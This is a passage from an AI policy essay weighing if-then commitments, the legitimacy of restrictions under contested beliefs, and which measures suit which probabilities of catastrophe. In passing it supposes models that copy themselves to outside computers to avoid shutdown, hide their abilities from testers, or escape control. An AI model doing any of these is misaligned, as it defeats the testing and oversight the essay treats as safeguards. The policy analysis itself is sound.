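The remaining response is a *conditional commitment*, often called an if-then commitment. A government or company states in advance what it will do if a particular warning sign appears. For example, if independent testers find that a model can copy itself to outside computers and avoid being shut down, its developer must stop using it until a regulator approves new safeguards.

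People who disagree about the risk can both accept such a commitment. A sceptic expects the sign never to appear, so to her the promise is nearly free, and someone who is worried gets a guarantee of action in the case he fears. Officials also get to decide with a better probability than they have today. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 5 per cent, and that the sign would appear for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it appears, the chance of danger rises to

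$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30,$$

or 30 per cent. If it does not appear, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A restriction that breaks even at 10 per cent would be a mistake before the test and sensible after a positive result. The restriction would also come into force in only 13.5 per cent of cases.

In this example, one dangerous model in five raises no alarm, and the share would be higher if models learned to hide their abilities from testers. About 70 per cent of the alarms are false, so a government that acts on every alarm will often restrict something safe, and the public may lose patience before the real danger comes.

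Conditional commitments also need enough time between the sign and the harm. If a licensing office takes two years to set up and the warning comes six months before the harm, licensing will start too late to prevent it. Winter and Bullock's case for building institutions early is strongest here. Whoever made the promise must also keep it when doing so goes against their interests. Companies can revise their own policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A commitment therefore deserves more trust if it is written into law and an outside body judges whether the sign has appeared.

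### Restricting freedom on disputed beliefs

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that cost-benefit analysis is wrong to treat a dollar spent on research and a dollar lost through a ban as equal. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open models owes the people and companies it restricts a justification that doesn't depend on their sharing its view of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor do not know how anyone could quantify the harm of breaking that principle, which is another reason they reject expected value as a guide to restrictions.

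They cite California's first attempt at an AI safety law in 2024 as evidence that the principle matters in practice. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but in their experience, many scholars and advocates also objected because they thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they didn't share.

The history of other technologies partly supports the argument. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released an encryption program. Officials feared that criminals would communicate in ways the police couldn't monitor. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the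 basis of online banking and commerce. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Covid-19 is a harder case for the principle. Governments closed schools and businesses while experts disagreed about how deadly the virus was and which measures worked. Reasonable people rejected some of those measures, then and later. If their disagreement had been enough to forbid every restriction, governments could have done very little in the first months. One possible distinction from AI catastrophe is that people disputed how great the danger was and how well the remedies worked, but could hardly deny that the disease was killing people. With AI, people dispute whether the danger exists at all. On that reading,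 the principle allows restrictions once a danger is established, but requires more than a survey of opinions to justify them before then.

That reading is risky because a danger that could end in extinction may not be established in time to prevent it. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that building such systems is safe. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment. A government that leaves developers alone because it accepts those theses is also relying on contested beliefs, and the public bears the consequences if they are wrong.

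Who should bear the burden of proof depends on whether developing powerful AI is more like publishing a book or storing explosives beside someone's house. A state has to justify stopping a publisher, but a person who wants to store explosives has to satisfy the state, and the neighbours need not prove that an explosion is likely. Ordinary AI development seems closer to publishing, while training a system that its own makers think might escape control seems closer to storing explosives. The legitimacy argument is therefore strong against broad restrictions on everyone who builds or shares models, but weaker against narrow duties on the few companies whose own tests or incidents have shown a danger.

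The two camps may also disagree less about restrictions than the argument implies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) includes measures to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and from improving itself without monitoring. Both measures limit what developers and users may do. People who expect very fast progress and people who expect slow progress can accept them for different reasons, which is roughly what the principle of legitimacy requires.

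### Which measures need a high probability

Even a very low probability of catastrophe is enough to justify technical staff in government, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger cyber defences. Some of these measures would be justified without any such risk, because they help with ordinary misuse and accidents. They restrict few people and can be redirected if the forecasts prove wrong. Expert disagreement over whether the risk is 1 or 20 per cent is no reason to postpone them.

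The case for planning for lost wages and tax revenue depends on the probability of a transformation, which is much higher than that of a catastrophe. Suppose a plan costs $1 billion, a badly handled transition would cost a country $10 trillion, and the plan would avoid 1 per cent of that loss. The plan is worth making if the probability of such a loss is above 1 per cent. LEAP's experts gave an average chance of 32 per cent that AI would matter at least as much by 2040 as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. Even if only one such transition in ten went that badly, the probability of the loss would be about 3 per cent, which is enough to justify the plan. Replacing payroll taxes or paying everyone an income, as the plan might require, would cost far more and can wait for signs such as a falling share of wages in national income.

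Independent audits, secure storage of model weights and short periods of testing before release impose moderate costs on a few large companies. A probability between a fraction of 1 per cent and a few per cent would justify them, provided the tests find real problems. The legitimacy objection is weaker here because the companies can usually still release their products and their customers lose little.

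Licences that decide who may build AI, bans on open models and a long halt to development need a much higher probability of catastrophe to justify them, probably at least several per cent and perhaps far more, because they forfeit large benefits and restrict people who have done no harm. They also need good evidence that they would reduce the risk. If laboratories elsewhere carried on, a halt in one country might barely reduce it, and then even a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe would not justify that halt. The country might still reasonably prepare to join an international halt and agree with others on which test results would start one.
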